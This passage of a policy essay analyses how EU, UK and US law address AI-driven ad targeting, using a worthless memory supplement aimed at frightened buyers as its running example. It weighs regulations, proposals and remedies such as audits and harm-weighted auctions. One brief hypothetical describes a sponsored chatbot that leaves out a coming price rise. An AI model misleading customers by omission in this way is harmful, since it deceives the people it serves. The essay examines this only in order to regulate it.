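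If the platform drops the health forums, the ban on sensitive data may no longer apply. The ban on profiling minors may not help a 15-year-old either, because a platform that protects privacy by keeping no records may not know the user's age, and the DSA does not require it to collect more data to find out.

### Rules on influence

The AI Act's bans on manipulative and exploitative AI systems can apply even if no one holds personal data. The Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of distorting their behaviour. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm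 or is reasonably likely to.

Fear about memory is not on the list of vulnerabilities, but if most of the frightened people are old, a regulator could argue that the system exploits their age. The regulator would not have to prove intent, because the effect is enough.

Significant harm is harder to show. Losing $30 on a useless supplement hardly qualifies, but a buyer who takes the supplement instead of seeing a doctor about early dementia may be significantly harmed. Thousands of small losses might count together under the ban on manipulative techniques, which also covers harm to a group, but the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities mentions only harm to a person. The act's preamble says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative.

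Under the ban on manipulative techniques, a regulator has to show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is the same comparison that defines uplift. The best evidence would come from a randomised holdout, which usually only the platform can run.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers the seller more directly. It forbids false claims that a product can cure an illness, so a seller who promises to reverse memory loss breaks the law no matter how the platform chose the audience. But if the ad shows only a woman searching for her keys and the name of the supplement, it makes no explicit claim, and a regulator would have to show that the seller fell short of professional standards and that the ad was likely to distort consumers' decisions.

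Regulators normally judge this by the average consumer. They can use the average member of a vulnerable group instead, if the group is clearly identifiable and the trader could have foreseen the effect on it. In this example, the seller knows the supplement is worthless but not who saw the ad. The platform may know which browsing patterns lead to sales without knowing that the product is worthless. Each can say it didn't know enough to foresee the harm.

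### Political advertising

The regulation on political advertising doesn't cover the supplement ad, but the same system could deliver an ad in which a party warns that its rival will close memory clinics. The regulation covers both the advertiser's choice of audience and the automated delivery that determines who sees the ad. Covering delivery matters because the system can direct the ad to frightened voters even if the party asks to reach everybody.

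Under the regulation, a company may use personal data to target or deliver online political ads only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The company may not use sensitive data to profile people or target anyone more than a year below voting age. These limits would probably cover the model on the phone, but they would not stop the party from choosing a health forum for its ads based on the forum's subject.

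Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU before the rules applied, citing legal uncertainty and difficulty complying. The regulation has therefore removed far more ads than it prohibits. Politicians can still post on these platforms for free, and the platforms still decide who sees the posts. A new party with few followers loses a way to reach voters that an established party may not need.

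### Chatbots and privacy technology

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) concluded in its November report that chatbots and AI agents change what companies must do to meet existing data protection requirements for advertising, but do not create new requirements. A company that lets an AI agent run its campaign remains responsible for the personal information the agent uses. It needs more than a label or a promise in a contract as evidence of how its suppliers' systems work. People also need to be able to recognise an ad and understand how their messages may have affected it.

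This reading would cover a chatbot that inferred a divorce from someone's recipes and used that to choose ads. It is less useful against the sponsored chatbot that tells every customer about recyclable boxes and never mentions that the price will double, which it could do without inferring anything about them. British consumer law, like the EU directive, forbids misleading omissions, so it fits this case better.

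Britain may also relax its consent rules. In May, the ICO (2026) advised the government to allow some online advertising to people who have not consented to the use of information on their devices, if safeguards remain.

In a guide published on November 12, IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising, asks regulators to treat privacy tools such as differential privacy as evidence of compliance, and at least as a reason for lower fines (Rijo, 2026, *Less permission, more math*). The association also wants these tools to count in an advertiser's favour when it claims a legitimate interest. Both of the guide's examples of the technology in use involve Google.

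The request about fines is reasonable when the offence is careless handling of data. Encrypting customer lists reduces a real risk, and the GDPR already requires regulators to consider a company's technical precautions. The request about legitimate interest goes further, because it could let more companies use personal data without consent. In the supplement example, frightened people would then lose the chance to refuse before their data is used, and the technology would not change the ads they see. They could still object afterwards, since the GDPR gives everyone the right to stop profiling for direct marketing.

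The timing may help IAB Europe. Rijo reports that in October EU governments agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would rewrite parts of the GDPR, including its definition of personal data. A narrower definition could put more systems like the one in the example outside the GDPR.

### The Commission's study and its critics

In October, the European Commission published a study of online advertising that found gaps in these laws. It concluded that the DSA had not yet shown whether large platforms' precautions prevent their advertising systems from harming people. In the supplement example, a platform can report that it has a policy on health products without showing that fewer frightened people buy useless ones.

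Dachwitz (2026) describes the 570-page study in *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung*, an article for the German news site Netzpolitik. The consultancy AWO, which carried out the study, traced most of the harms to the market's reliance on personal data. It discussed political manipulation and dangers to teenagers and people with addictions. It also cited an estimate that advertisers may have lost a quarter of their EU online spending in 2025 to fraud, such as fake clicks by bots.

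CCIA Europe (2025), which represents technology companies, objected to the preliminary findings. AWO had suggested removing personal data from the requests that websites send to advertisers during an auction. CCIA Europe replied that companies would exchange the data in other, possibly less transparent ways, and that ads chosen only by context would not earn publishers enough. It also cited research finding that 75% of small European businesses rely on online advertising to compete with larger firms, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them need personal data to do so.

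By contrast, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2025) argues that the GDPR's broad definitions have led to weak enforcement and that the newer laws help but do not go far enough.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal's explanatory memorandum refers to a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

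The article on advertising is much narrower. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would extend the DSA's two bans on profiling with sensitive data and on profiling minors to traders that are not online platforms. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits it. The supplement campaign could therefore avoid the new article the same way it avoids the DSA.

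Two other changes in the proposal might cover the ad. The first would ban any online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, although it is unclear whether selecting an ad counts as operating an interface. The second would extend the definition of a vulnerable group to people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune or circumstance. Fear of dementia might qualify, but a regulator would still need evidence of how the ad affects frightened people.

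The Commission also wants to enforce consumer law itself in large cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Currently, the Commission can only help national authorities coordinate, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the proposal, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force.

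Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, calls the proposal a missed opportunity because it leaves the advertising industry's tracking and data trading largely untouched. But three retail associations asked lawmakers to focus on enforcement and avoid new burdens on companies that already comply, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Talavera de la Esperanza (2025), in *The Digital Fairness Act and the EU's Simplification Paradox*, written for IAB Europe, had objected that the missing ban would require companies to collect data about people's health or finances to find out who was vulnerable. Companies could not lawfully do this without explicit consent, the paper argued, so the ban would in effect end personalised advertising. This is a strong objection to a rule that requires companies to identify each vulnerable person, but regulators can also measure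 what happens to a group.

### American law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. This standard suits advertising better than the AI Act's threshold because the FTC can add up the losses of thousands of supplement buyers.

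In 2017, the FTC and New York's attorney general sued the maker of the supplement Prevagen over claims that it improves memory. A federal court ordered the company to stop making such claims in December 2024. The authorities did not need to know how any platform had chosen the audience, but the case took almost eight years.

Other American rules protect minors. Under federal rules that companies had to follow by April 2026, online services generally need separate parental permission before they share data about children under 13 for targeted advertising. Maryland goes further and bans targeted ads to people a company knows, or should know, are under 18.

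The US Justice Department came closer to regulating outcomes when it settled a housing discrimination case with Meta in 2022. Meta agreed to compare the people who saw each housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, and to adjust delivery if the groups differed too much. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference to 10% or less for about 92% of the ads by sex and 81% by estimated race. Meta estimated race from surnames and postcodes and added noise to the totals, so the system could correct a difference between groups without labelling individuals for advertisers.

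### Remedies aimed at influence

A similar audit could test the supplement campaign. In the earlier example, 87% of buyers were frightened about their memory when the platform chose who saw the ad by browsing pattern, compared with 29% when it showed the ad at random. An auditor could measure these shares to within about 5 or 6 percentage points by surveying 200 consenting buyers from each campaign. This answers much of Talavera de la Esperanza's objection, because nobody would have to identify every frightened user.

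The audit would not prove exploitation, since frightened people would also be the main buyers of a memory treatment that worked. The auditor would need to check refunds, complaints and the product itself. Buyers who reply to a survey may also differ from those who don't.

Lawmakers could instead limit what platforms may optimise ads for, for example by banning optimisation for purchases of risky products. A casino could then ask Meta for people who might click on its ad, but not for those who might deposit the most. Judging by Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment, this would raise the typical advertiser's cost per extra customer by roughly 30%. Restricting platforms to optimising for clicks is a poor safeguard against scam ads, though, because the people who click on them may be the people at risk.

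Another option is to include harm in the auction. For each person, the platform could calculate

value = bid × P(purchase) − charge × P(complaint)

Suppose the supplement seller bids $10 per sale and competing ads are worth 10 cents per impression. An impression is worth 23 cents to the seller for people with the suspicious browsing pattern and 6 cents for others, so the seller wins only among the people most likely to be frightened. If those people have a 1% chance of complaining and others have a 0.1% chance, a charge of $20 per complaint lowers the values to 3 and 4 cents, and the seller loses both auctions. Meta's surcharge for suspected scammers depends on the advertiser, whereas this charge rises with the predicted harm to the person who would see the ad.

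Complaints would be a weak measure of harm, because someone who believes a supplement is working will not complain, and a gambler may be too ashamed to. Platforms would also have an incentive to make complaining difficult, so an outside body would have to check the figures.

Publishing the results of experiments would help regulators prove that an ad changed behaviour. The largest platforms already have to keep public databases of ads, and The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing guidelines to make these more useful. The databases show who paid for an ad and how many people it reached, but platforms do not have to report how many people changed their behaviour because of it. Lawmakers could require holdout results for sectors such as gambling, credit and health products, pooled across campaigns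 because most single tests are too small. Supplement sellers could also use detailed results to choose whom to target, so it may be safer to share those results only with approved researchers.

A switch to contextual advertising would stop a casino from following a gambler from site to site and waiting for payday. The supplement seller could still advertise beside an article on memory loss and reach many frightened readers. But doctors and journalists who read the article might also see the ad, which would make it easier for somebody to report it. Publishers would bear the cost, as CCIA Europe warns, and small advertisers probably would too.

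Free speech protections limit some of these remedies, especially in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing without the doctors' consent. The court treated the law as a restriction on speech, so an American ban on using certain data for ads could face the same challenge. Governments have much more freedom to forbid misleading commercial claims. It would be easier for them to stop the supplement seller from promising a cure than to stop a casino from offering a genuine bonus.

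European courts allow wider restrictions, even on political speech. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. The majority gave weight to the other ways campaigners could reach the public, including the internet.
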